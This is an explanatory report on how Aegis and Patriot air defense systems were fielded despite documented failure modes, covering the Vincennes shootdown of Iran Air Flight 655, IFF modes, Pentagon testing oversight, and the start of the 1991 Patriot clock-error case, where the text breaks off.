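# Automated weapons fielded despite known failure modes, and the pressures behind it

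## How an automated air defense weapon decides, and how it is approved for service

In an automated weapon, a computer performs some or all of the steps between detecting an object and firing at it. Militaries have long used such weapons in air defense, where targets arrive too fast for people to plot and compare by hand. The two most relevant here are Aegis, the combat system aboard the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's system of ground radars, control stations and missile launchers. Patriot has been in service since January 1984.

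Crews of both have shot down aircraft by mistake. Before several of those shootdowns, someone who built, tested, studied or used the weapon had already described in writing how it could fail. The armed forces still fielded it (gave it to units that may use it in combat) or kept it in service. The pattern runs from an Aegis cruiser in 1988 to AI targeting software in 2026. To see where each weapon failed and who could have kept it out of service, readers need to know the basics of how a radar echo leads to a launch and how a written requirement becomes a weapon in a unit's hands.

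### From radar echo to launch

When an aircraft flies toward a Patriot battery, the radar picks up successive echoes. The computer joins them into a track, a running record of one detected object that includes its position, speed and a label. A track is an inference, and radio interference can produce one when no object is there.

An interrogator then transmits a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies in code. This system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but never that it is hostile, because a hostile bomber and a friendly jet with a dead transponder both fail to reply.

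The computer also classifies the track, labeling the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions). The label matters because a crew may be free to fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile but have to ask permission to fire at an aircraft.

If there are several tracks, software ranks them by danger and matches them to launchers, which engineers call threat evaluation and weapons assignment. It was developed partly to save money. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain in *The Human Side of Automation* that gun crews used to put up a "curtain of steel" with little coordination between units. Guided missiles cost too much for that, so commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each target. An earlier Army command system called Missile Minder already recommended which units should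 engage which targets, and Patriot's designers moved part of that logic into the weapon.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defense systems, divides the firing process into four steps. First, the radar and computer observe an object to establish what it is and whose it is. The crew then orients itself by judging whether the object is hostile and a valid target, using information from outside the system and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when the crew may shoot. The third step is to decide, and the fourth is to act. An operator can still abort the missile in flight. The battery works with a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several control stations, and an Air Force authority, which grants permission to engage.

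Orienting is the step where a person adds something the computer lacks. It is also the step that a fast target squeezes hardest.

### The IFF modes

IFF equipment works in several modes, and confusion between them matters in later cases. *Modes of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes how the older modes work. The interrogator sends two pulses, and the gap between them indicates the mode. The transponder replies on another frequency with a code that the user has set on thumbwheels. In these older modes, the reply doesn't indicate which mode it belongs to, so the interrogator sorts replies by keeping track of which mode it last used. A pilot can dial the wrong code, and an operator can attach a genuine reply to the wrong track.

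- Mode 1 returns a two-digit code for the aircraft's mission, without encryption.
- Mode 2 returns a four-digit code for the particular unit, which ground crews set on fighters before takeoff.
- Mode 3 returns a four-digit code that air traffic controllers assign, and since it is the same as the civilian Mode A, airliners answer it too.
- Mode 4 uses an encrypted question and reply, which makes it, according to RF Cafe's *IFF identification friend or foe*, the only one of these first four that truly separates friend from foe.
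- Mode 5 is its successor, with newer encryption, more data, and a last-chance query before weapon release that a transponder should answer even when it is on standby.

Mode 4 dates from the 1960s, and the Pentagon's program office for IFF required every system to convert to Mode 5 by June 30, 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Just like top gun* (2020). In June 2013, American and allied forces tested Mode 5 for two weeks off the US East Coast, flying 272 sorties. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, part of the fiscal 2014 reporting by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes problems with Aegis and Patriot, the weapons that most needed the conversion. Aegis could not come online at the start because the published instructions for switching on its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Neither Aegis nor Patriot could make full use of the last-chance query. The test office put the details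 in a classified assessment and asked for both weapons to be tested again.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The difference between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes looks small on a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. Semi-automatic mode fits level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic mode fits level six, where the operator has a limited time to veto.

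Hawley thinks the practical difference is far larger, because Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high tolerance for mistakes made sense in a nuclear war and at that height. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where a mistaken label is much more likely. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. It is also close to all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can steer an engagement already under way.

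Before 1984, Hawley took part in studies that supported not using Patriot's automatic mode against ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot, it directed units not to use the mode at all. The mode stayed in the weapon because the software existed and a Cold War attack might someday require it.

There are good reasons to automate these decisions. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to approve each step, which is why the Army used automatic mode in combat in 1991. In an attack by many missiles at once, a crew trying to approve each step would be overwhelmed. Hawley accepts these reasons, and considers it an error to trust the machine too little as well as too much.

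### Why supervising a machine is hard

In automatic mode, the crew's job becomes supervisory control, in which a person watches an automated system and steps in when it errs. Decades of research suggest that this is more demanding than running the engagement by hand.

One problem is that people are bad at staying vigilant when they watch a display for hours and nothing unusual happens. An Army general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help in 2004 described the Patriot crew's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

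The panic comes from losing situation awareness, which Hawley and colleagues, following the engineer Mica Endsley, define as perceiving what is out there, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. A supervisor has to rebuild that picture within the critical minute, while an operator who has made every decision up to then already has it. Skills also fade when the machine does the routine work, and simulators only partly restore them, because the extreme situations where a person must intervene are the hardest to train for.

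More automation tends to call for more training, although organizations often expect the reverse. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the manual requires. He also doubts that anyone knows what adequate training would be. This is one practitioner's judgment, formed mostly on one family of weapons, but it agrees with what he reports about airline pilots who rely too heavily on automated flight controls. It bears on the common practice of leaving a known flaw in place and relying on the operator to catch it. This practice depends entirely on the operator, the part of the system that research gives the least reason to trust.

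### The path to service

A major American weapon normally passes through seven steps. The milestone decision authority, the most powerful official in the process, approves each move from one phase to the next.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An armed service states what the weapon must do | The service's leaders |
| Development | A contractor designs it under a program office | The milestone decision authority; Congress, by withholding money |
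| Developmental test | Contractor and government engineers check the design | The milestone decision authority |
| Low-rate production | The contractor builds a small number, partly for testing | The milestone decision authority; Congress |
| Operational test | Ordinary troops try the weapon under realistic conditions | DOT&E can refuse to approve the test plan, which blocks the test |
| Full-rate production | The contractor builds in quantity | The milestone decision authority; Congress |
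| Fielding | Units receive the weapon | The service's leaders and, for a given use, commanders |

The main legal barrier comes between low-rate and full-rate production. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapon program may not enter full-rate production until troops have finished the initial operational test and the director of DOT&E has reported on it. The director must give an opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same report as the defense secretary, without anyone softening it first, though the secretary may attach comments. Computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test, and the contractor's employees may take part in the test only in jobs they would also do in combat.

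This system is good at producing knowledge about a weapon but weaker at ensuring that anyone acts on it. The director cannot veto a weapon, and once Congress has the report, the Pentagon may go ahead with one that failed. The barrier also applies only to full-rate production, so troops can lawfully go to war earlier with a weapon whose operational test is unfinished. Congress acknowledged this in 2006, when it added a clause for cases in which the department decides on operational use before the full-rate decision. The director must then report "as soon as practicable" afterward.

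### Waterfall development and concurrency

The way the Pentagon builds software can make a flaw expensive to fix long before the operational test. In waterfall development, a program moves through fixed stages, from requirements to design to coding to testing, and the weapon's users mostly give their views at the end. Hawley speaks of an "irreversible waterfall," in which the schedule and budget leave little room for a redesign by the time users object.

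*Machine Failing*, a 2024 journal article on software in military accidents, builds a general theory on this point. Earlier theories of accidents focused on how organizations run a system once they have it, but the article traces the cause to the design stage. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept phase. The article argues that late feedback does harm in three ways: interfaces are confusing, developers miss hazards that users would have spotted, and known hazards remain because removing them costs too much. An early Patriot control panel is an example of the third. Hawley tested it with users and found it so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings," but the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway.

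The usual remedy is to build in short cycles and involve users early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the office that investigates federal spending for Congress, found that Pentagon test policies largely lacked these practices for the two acquisition pathways that receive most of the funding. In another review, GAO urged the Navy to ensure that warfighters were consistently represented in test planning, but the Navy did not agree. *Machine Failing* concedes that even well-consulted users cannot foresee every situation, and that sequential development may suit hardware well enough.

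Concurrency means starting production of a weapon before its development and testing are finished. A little concurrency is normal, since the Pentagon has traditionally used weapons from low-rate production for the operational test. But each weapon built before a test reveals a defect adds to the repairs needed, which gives people more reason to argue that the defect is tolerable.

### Faster fielding since 2025

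The path to service has recently become shorter for many weapons. In November 2025 the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* called for buying equipment faster, even when it does "not meet every requirement." The Defense News copy of *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's reasoning: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because troops fight with older equipment while they wait, and GAO put the average time to a first usable capability at about 12 years for 79 major programs.

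Independent testing shrank over the same period. Hegseth ordered cuts at DOT&E in May 2025, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list went from 265 programs to 173, which GAO attributes to several causes, not only the staff cuts. Many newer weapons use the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the traditional steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the list in February 2026. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use this pathway to avoid some operational tests, and that more weapons may now reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not report that any service had avoided tests this way. Losing half their office's posts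 may have affected the staff's view, but they also read the test results.

The public also has less information about weapons testing. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website, and that two members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026.

### Four grades of knowledge

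A known failure mode is a way a system goes wrong that someone developing, testing, studying or using it had recorded before the harm occurred. Requiring a record excludes failures recognized only in hindsight. But the definition covers both a failure that a psychologist has predicted and one that an engineer has already finished a repair for. These require very different responses from an official who hears of them, so the cases need a finer scale.

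The lowest grade is a failure *predicted by analysis* of the design or of research on similar systems. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, warned that operators of automated air defense would notice abnormal situations late, respond slowly and lose their skills. The Army published this nine years before Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The second grade is a failure *seen in tests*, such as the trouble that Patriot and Aegis had with Mode 5 in 2013. The third is a failure *reported by users* in service, such as the close calls with friendly aircraft in accounts that circulated after Patriot's first war. The highest grade is a failure *understood with a fix in hand*, where engineers know the cause and have a remedy but units in the field are still without it, as happened with a Patriot clock error in 1991.

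Blame in each case depends on the highest grade of knowledge anyone had reached before the harm, and on whether that knowledge reached someone who could stop the weapon. A prediction alone is fairly weak ground for blame. Hawley admits that specialists like him are very good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak on when and how often. An official with many such warnings cannot easily tell which will matter, and people remember the warnings that came true better than the rest. Test results and users' reports remove much of that excuse because the failure has already happened, though how often it will recur in combat may still be a guess. Once a fix exists, uncertainty about the cause is no defense. Cost, time, or a belief that the conditions that trigger the fault will not arise can still delay the repair.

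## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus A300 had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship's Aegis computer had correctly tracked the airliner throughout as climbing, inside its assigned airway, and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them.

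Most of what is known about those minutes comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. Its evidence is much firmer about the ship's systems than about the crew. Fogarty's team had magnetic tapes of the radar and computer data, recorded second by second. But *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, points out that no tape preserved what the crew said over the ship's internal voice circuits, so the team reconstructed it from the crew's memories. The team also could not recover what Captain Will Rogers III and his air-warfare officer had selected on their own consoles.

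### The seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers. In May 1987 Iraq had attacked the American frigate Stark by mistake. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement and stressed to captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first.

On the morning of July 3 the frigate Elmer Montgomery reported Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. Vincennes headed north and sent ahead a helicopter, whose crew reported coming under fire at 9:45 local time. The two warships closed in, two of the gunboats turned toward them, and Rogers obtained permission to engage. The ships opened fire at 10:13. They were still firing four minutes later when the radar picked up Flight 655, 47 nautical miles away and heading toward them. Bandar Abbas serves both civilian and military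 aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there.

The identification supervisor checked an airline schedule at his console, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. He also queried the aircraft from a panel that displays raw IFF replies from a chosen area, called a gate. He had set the gate over the airfield, and selecting a track on the display did not move it. He left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. At about 10:20 he reported a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which naval intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

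Fogarty thought the Mode 2 reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Layers of air near the sea were bending radio waves that day and extending the range of the ship's equipment, an effect called ducting. Aegis's central computer, which attaches each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode 2 reply for Flight 655. But the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit, and an operator put that label on the large screens. One man jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

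American ships sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. The military warnings were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" and finally to an "Iranian F-14." The international warnings gave a course, speed and position, but Vincennes left out the four-digit code the airliner's transponder was sending, which would have shown the pilot the message was for him. Fogarty later recommended adding it. He also thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international frequency, because the pilot was climbing after takeoff and talking to two sets of controllers.

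Rogers told his superior, the admiral commanding American forces in the Gulf, that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. The admiral agreed but told him to warn it first. At 20 miles Rogers held off, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the plane. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and to keep the other pointed at the gunboats, an officer ordered a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment around the control room. When the plane was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began calling out a falling altitude whenever the circuit was free. Others remembered him yelling by the end. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed the reports on without checking them, and Rogers gave the order to fire just after 10:24. The first missile hit the plane at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

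| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude held by Aegis | Altitudes that crew members later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:22 | 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 feet | 9,000 and 10,500 feet |
| 10:23 | 15 | about 11,000 feet | 7,700, 7,800 and 11,000 feet |
| 10:24, launch | 10 | 12,950 feet | 6,000–7,000, 7,800, and 10,000 feet and falling |

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, was tracking the same plane. One of her operators read its altitude and civilian code and judged it to be an airliner. A shipmate recalled that they had reported this to the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides decided that the plane was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere.

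For several weeks, the public account followed the Vincennes crew's version. In a statement that day, President Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted Crowe on each point.

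### What the Navy found about Aegis

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed." He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the computer.

Strong evidence supports this finding. The radar's measurements show a steady climb until impact, as do the altitude reports that the airliner's transponder sent until three seconds before it. Witnesses aboard Sides, another ship with different equipment, confirmed the climb and the civilian code. The crew had finished aligning the radar's signal processor in early May, and weekly tests since then had shown no significant decline. Fogarty listed faults in other equipment: one of the ship's close-range defensive guns was out of order, one console in the control room was down, and a routine check after the shootdown found that one of the 16 phase shifters in the IFF antenna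 had no power. He concluded that no maintenance problem in Aegis had contributed to the accident. Any role Aegis played in the 290 deaths must therefore have come from something other than its radar or its calculations.

Fogarty's wording is still consistent with that, because a system can meet its specification while the specification omits something its users need. Crowe accepted the finding and pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to distinguish types of aircraft. In the same endorsement, he asked for more "human engineering" on the displays, after a demonstration made him think captains needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

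### Stress and "scenario fulfillment"

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. They attributed the discrepancy to "scenario fulfillment," in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. By their account, once the tactical information coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, he perceived the descent that an attack would involve.

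The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the July 4 weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. An operator on Sides, whose crew was not in a gun battle, identified the plane correctly, which also supports this explanation. But Sides had different equipment too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of stress from that of the displays.

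The timing doesn't fit the theory well. By Fogarty's reconstruction, the coordinator became convinced soon after the false Mode 2 report at about 10:20, but the altitudes reaching Rogers stayed correct until nearly 10:24. A bias strong enough to make people mistake a climb for a dive therefore had no visible effect on the numbers for more than three minutes. The bias may have needed the pressure of the last minute to take effect, but a theory that can explain both early and late errors is hard to refute. Fogarty suggested a more ordinary explanation. The coordinator may have read out only the distance, which was shrinking, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his readout. *Machine Failing* cites later researchers who blame information overload and awkward displays instead of a shared bias.

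Stress and expectation better explain why the air-warfare officer did not check the reports that the aircraft was diving. He had an altitude readout on his console, but said of the men making the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, gave him a letter of censure for not checking. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed.

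### The displays, and an objection from the 1970s

The captain and his senior officers worked mainly from four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed each track's position, speed, direction and label. The screens could not show altitude in real time. To see it, an officer had to look down at a smaller console readout, which gave altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling.

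That omission mattered more in the Gulf than it would have on the open sea. Fogarty observed that the Navy had designed its methods for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for the open sea. In the Gulf, where ships had little time to react and civilian air routes covered at least half the navigable water, he considered altitude one of the best available signs that an aircraft was not hostile. He recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens. Crowe also wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending".

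Matt Jaffe had asked for something similar more than a decade earlier, when he was a systems engineer in the mid-1970s at RCA, the prime contractor for Aegis. He had served during the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. According to *Machine Failing*, he pushed for an indicator of how fast a track's altitude was changing, but it was not included. Without it, operators in combat had to work out the change themselves by subtracting readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalls "literally screaming" at his boss that RCA had hired him for his combat experience and should either listen to him or fire him.

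The Navy had little chance to overrule RCA on such points. The program followed a Pentagon software standard, 1679A, that relied on waterfall development and restricted designers and users from revising the initial specification together. RCA wrote the software requirements and sent them to the Navy. Jaffe says the Navy's reviewers came back for "one meeting of a few hours." *Machine Failing* cites this as evidence for its theory about late feedback. After the shootdown, the psychologist Richard Pew testified to Congress that designers decide what to automate while they are defining a system's basic architecture, and he called for better ways to study human performance at that stage.

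Jaffe's story is the closest this case has to a warning about the exact error the crew made, but it is one man's recollection of an argument with his boss, told long after the accident had proved him right. His account does not explain why RCA refused or show that his objection ever reached the Navy.

It is also uncertain whether his indicator would have saved the airliner. An arrow pointing up on the large screen would have shown everyone that the coordinator was wrong. But Crist argued that the readout already on the air-warfare officer's console would have exposed the error immediately, and he was mostly right. A single reading could not have shown that the plane was climbing, but a figure above 12,000 feet was hard to reconcile with a plane diving through 7,800. The displays made checking slower than it should have been, but still possible.

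### One track number, two aircraft

Dotterway offers another explanation for the reported dive, in which an operator read out accurate information about the wrong plane. She took the sequence of events from Rogers's own account, given in a talk and a series of interviews after the shootdown, and compared it with the data in the Fogarty report.

American and allied ships shared their tracks over a radio data link. Each ship drew its track numbers from its own block, so that everyone could refer to an aircraft by the same number. At 10:17 Vincennes gave Flight 655 the number 4474. Sides detected it at almost the same moment and numbered it 4130, which was from the wrong block, then dropped off the link and came back with the number 4131. Aegis automatically matched 4474 and 4131 as the same aircraft, adopted 4131, and released 4474 for reuse. It had no means of alerting the operators.

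In the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer Spruance then gave the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack plane. The British warship Manchester passed that track into the link Vincennes was using. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and the computer returned the A-6's figures. Rogers was told that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

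Dotterway's analysis of the tapes supports part of this. At 10:22 someone at a fire-control console on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The correlation between altitude and distance was only −0.29 when she included that reading, but −0.997 without it, close to the straight line expected from a single plane climbing steadily toward the ship. So two aircraft had carried the number 4474 within five minutes, and at least one operator had called up the wrong one. Fogarty's timeline includes the same five-second selection, but he drew no conclusion from it.

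It is much less certain that this mix-up produced the reports of a dive, though some of the testimony fits. One operator remembered the plane reaching 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and then descending, but the airliner was really at 8,400 feet and the A-6 was near 12,000. Anyone who saw the A-6's altitude and then the airliner's would have seen an apparent drop. Two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's speed and well above the airliner's, which was about 380.

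Other facts fit this explanation poorly. The A-6's distance and bearing were very different from the airliner's, and an operator who selected a track could see both. Number 4474 also dropped out of the ship's system about 40 seconds after the five-second selection, apparently before the coordinator first called out a falling altitude. Rogers also had an obvious interest in blaming the computer. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up on the data link, but he checked only whether two aircraft had shared the number 4131, so his check did not address the claim about 4474.

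The most plausible reading is that the reused number may have started the crew's belief that Flight 655 was descending, and that something else sustained it. If so, Jaffe's indicator would not have helped at that moment, because it would have correctly shown the A-6 descending. An alert that the number had changed would have been more useful.

### The captain and the hurried deployment

Some analysts have also called Rogers reckless for taking the ship into Iranian waters, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents. *Machine Failing* also places Vincennes inside Iran's territorial waters, although the ship's radio warnings described her as in international waters.

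The Department of Defense record on Rogers is mixed. He went toward the gunboats at high speed after his helicopter reported fire. When he asked permission to shoot at them, his superior first made him confirm that they were not leaving. But he told investigators that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned toward him. He also let the supposed F-14 come ten miles closer than the range at which he had said he would fire, which is hard to reconcile with eagerness to shoot.

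Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and recommended no discipline for anyone. This verdict deserves less deference than his technical findings because he was a staff director at Central Command, which was responsible for the operation. Aggressiveness cannot explain why sailors reported a dive that was not happening, but it might explain why they had so little time. Crowe acknowledged that Aegis loses much of its advantage close to an airfield because its long-range radar no longer gives the crew extra minutes. A captain who had stayed farther from Bandar Abbas would have had more time and might have avoided the gun battle.

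The Navy had sent the ship to the Gulf in a hurry. On April 20 it ordered Vincennes to leave a fleet exercise, and the ship sailed from San Diego five days later. Vincennes skipped two more exercises, in California and Hawaii, that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. Its crew instead had four days of training in the Philippines, along with a briefing on lessons from using the ship's type of radar in the Gulf.

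Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missile, which could reach its target within seconds of launch from the coast, was the reason for the rush. Crowe called an Aegis cruiser the Navy's most capable defense against it and strongly endorsed the deployment. This was a serious argument, because Iran had already hit an American-flagged tanker with a Silkworm.

Vincennes held the Navy's top readiness ratings, and Fogarty found her adequately trained except in one post. For the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and also given him the radio reports to headquarters. An officer who had not finished qualifying took over coordinating the ship's air defense. Crist thought this removed a second check on what the operators were reporting. *Machine Failing* adds, from a Newsweek investigation, that the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to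 hold sticky notes. None of this proves that the two missing exercises would have helped, since the crew had already practiced picking out attackers among ordinary air traffic in the Philippines, and that was the task they later got wrong.

### The tests before the shootdown

Aegis had been through operational tests at sea and on land, and people in the Pentagon knew they were too easy. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined the operational tests of six weapons, including the version of Aegis planned for a new class of destroyers. The Navy relied partly on earlier results from its Aegis cruisers, a group that included Vincennes, so GAO reviewed those results too.

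In the sea trials, the crews had several ways to work out what was coming:

- Safety rules and the layout of the range meant that target drones could come from only one sector.
- Aircraft dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and left the area before each test that involved jamming, which revealed when and where to look.
- Notices on board gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and named the aircraft that would launch the drones.

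A member of the Navy's test force told GAO that it took no "mental magician" to know the direction of attack. The testers argued that the advance warning did not matter because Aegis could run fully automatically. In the Gulf, however, the crew identified aircraft themselves, so their performance under surprise mattered a great deal.

Some Aegis tests simulated engagements on land, at RCA's site in Moorestown, New Jersey. In 1983 the Pentagon's outgoing director of testing, a Navy admiral, rejected a draft test plan for the destroyers. He considered Moorestown too unrealistic and called for live missile shots before any major production decision. GAO found no such shots in any later plan. It also found that success rates in the simulations had not predicted success rates at sea, although the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, had told Congress that the correlation was "excellent."

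The Navy's test force had listed many of Moorestown's limitations in its reports. DOT&E left the list out of its September 1986 report to Congress and described the testing as adequate. Chelimsky (1988) headed the GAO review and testified about it to a House panel in *Weapons Testing*. She said her team had found no sign that DOT&E influenced the decision to build the destroyers, except by supporting it.

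GAO finished its fieldwork in March 1988, so hindsight did not shape what its investigators looked for, but it did not publish the report until July 26, more than three weeks after the shootdown. GAO worried that Aegis might miss incoming missiles in a real attack, and the unclassified report does not mention airliners. Fogarty more directly addressed the risk of mistaking an airliner for an attacker when he suggested that some drones in future exercises should fly like airliners, with civilian codes, near simulated attackers.

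### Which defects were known, and when

| Defect | Who raised it, and when | Known before July 3, 1988? |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator of climb or descent | Jaffe, to his boss at RCA in the mid-1970s | Yes, if his later recollection is accurate |
| Tests that let crews anticipate the attack | The testing director in 1983 (on the Moorestown site); the Navy's test force; GAO by March 1988 | Yes, inside the government |
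| Poor coordination with airline traffic | The frigate Halyburton's near miss, June 1988 | Yes |
| IFF gate that does not follow the selected track | Fogarty, July 1988 | No earlier warning on record |
| No altitude on the large screens | Fogarty, July 1988 | No earlier warning on record |
| Track numbers that change without an alert | Rogers and Dotterway, 1990–1992 | No earlier warning on record |

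The engineers who built the IFF panel presumably knew that its gate stayed where the operator put it, but nothing in the Fogarty report suggests that anyone had recorded that this could cause the panel to label an airliner as a fighter.

This makes Vincennes a weaker case of fielding despite a known failure mode than its reputation suggests. Jaffe's objection was a failure predicted by analysis, the lowest grade of knowledge, and even that depends on his memory. The well-documented criticism of the tests established that nobody knew how Aegis crews would perform under surprise, but it did not identify a particular way they would fail. No one had a fix ready. Fogarty recommended changes to the large screens and the IFF panel, and the Navy kept Aegis as its main air defense system. Another cruiser, Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter with it in 2024. In 1996 the United States agreed to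 pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault.

The clearest advance warning came in the Gulf on June 8, when the frigate Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways crew answered, turned as it directed, and nearly collided with another civilian plane. Air traffic controllers in Dubai protested formally, and an American embassy apologized. On June 28, the Gulf command sent its ships airline flight information for the first time. The message listed Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 9:50 on Tuesdays and Sundays, and Vincennes shot it down on a Sunday.

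## The Patriot clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On the night of February 25, 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 98, the worst Iraqi attack of the war. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base two miles away, never fired because its computer discarded the missile's track and the crew saw nothing. This differed from the failure on Vincennes, where the crew misjudged a track that the computer had correct.

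The operators knew that a missile was coming. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper citing Aviation Week, reports that a unit farther forward had tracked the Scud as it passed. Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the base, and he could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. His account comes from Army documents obtained by the Associated Press and reported in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). A more alert crew could not have saved the barracks, because an operator cannot authorize a shot at a target that the computer does not display.

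### From a rounding error to a missed target

Patriot's designers expected it to fight in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the Army put its batteries in permanent positions and used them against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound, as GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains.

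To find a Scud, the radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object would appear next, an area called the range gate. The radar then processed echoes only from inside the gate. If the object appeared there, the computer accepted it as a Scud. Otherwise, it treated the first detection as a false alarm.

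The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form. It runs 0.000110011001100... without end, much as one third does in decimals. The computer's 24-bit register kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest, so the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), according to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. That is too small by about 0.0000000954, and the clock therefore lost that fraction of a second at every tick. In 100 hours it ticked 3.6 million times:

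3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud covers more than half a kilometer in that time. The third column below gives the distances GAO published, and the fourth gives distances calculated from the Scud speed of 3,750 miles per hour stated elsewhere in the same report.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Gate shift, GAO's table (meters) | Gate shift at 3,750 mph (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
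| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
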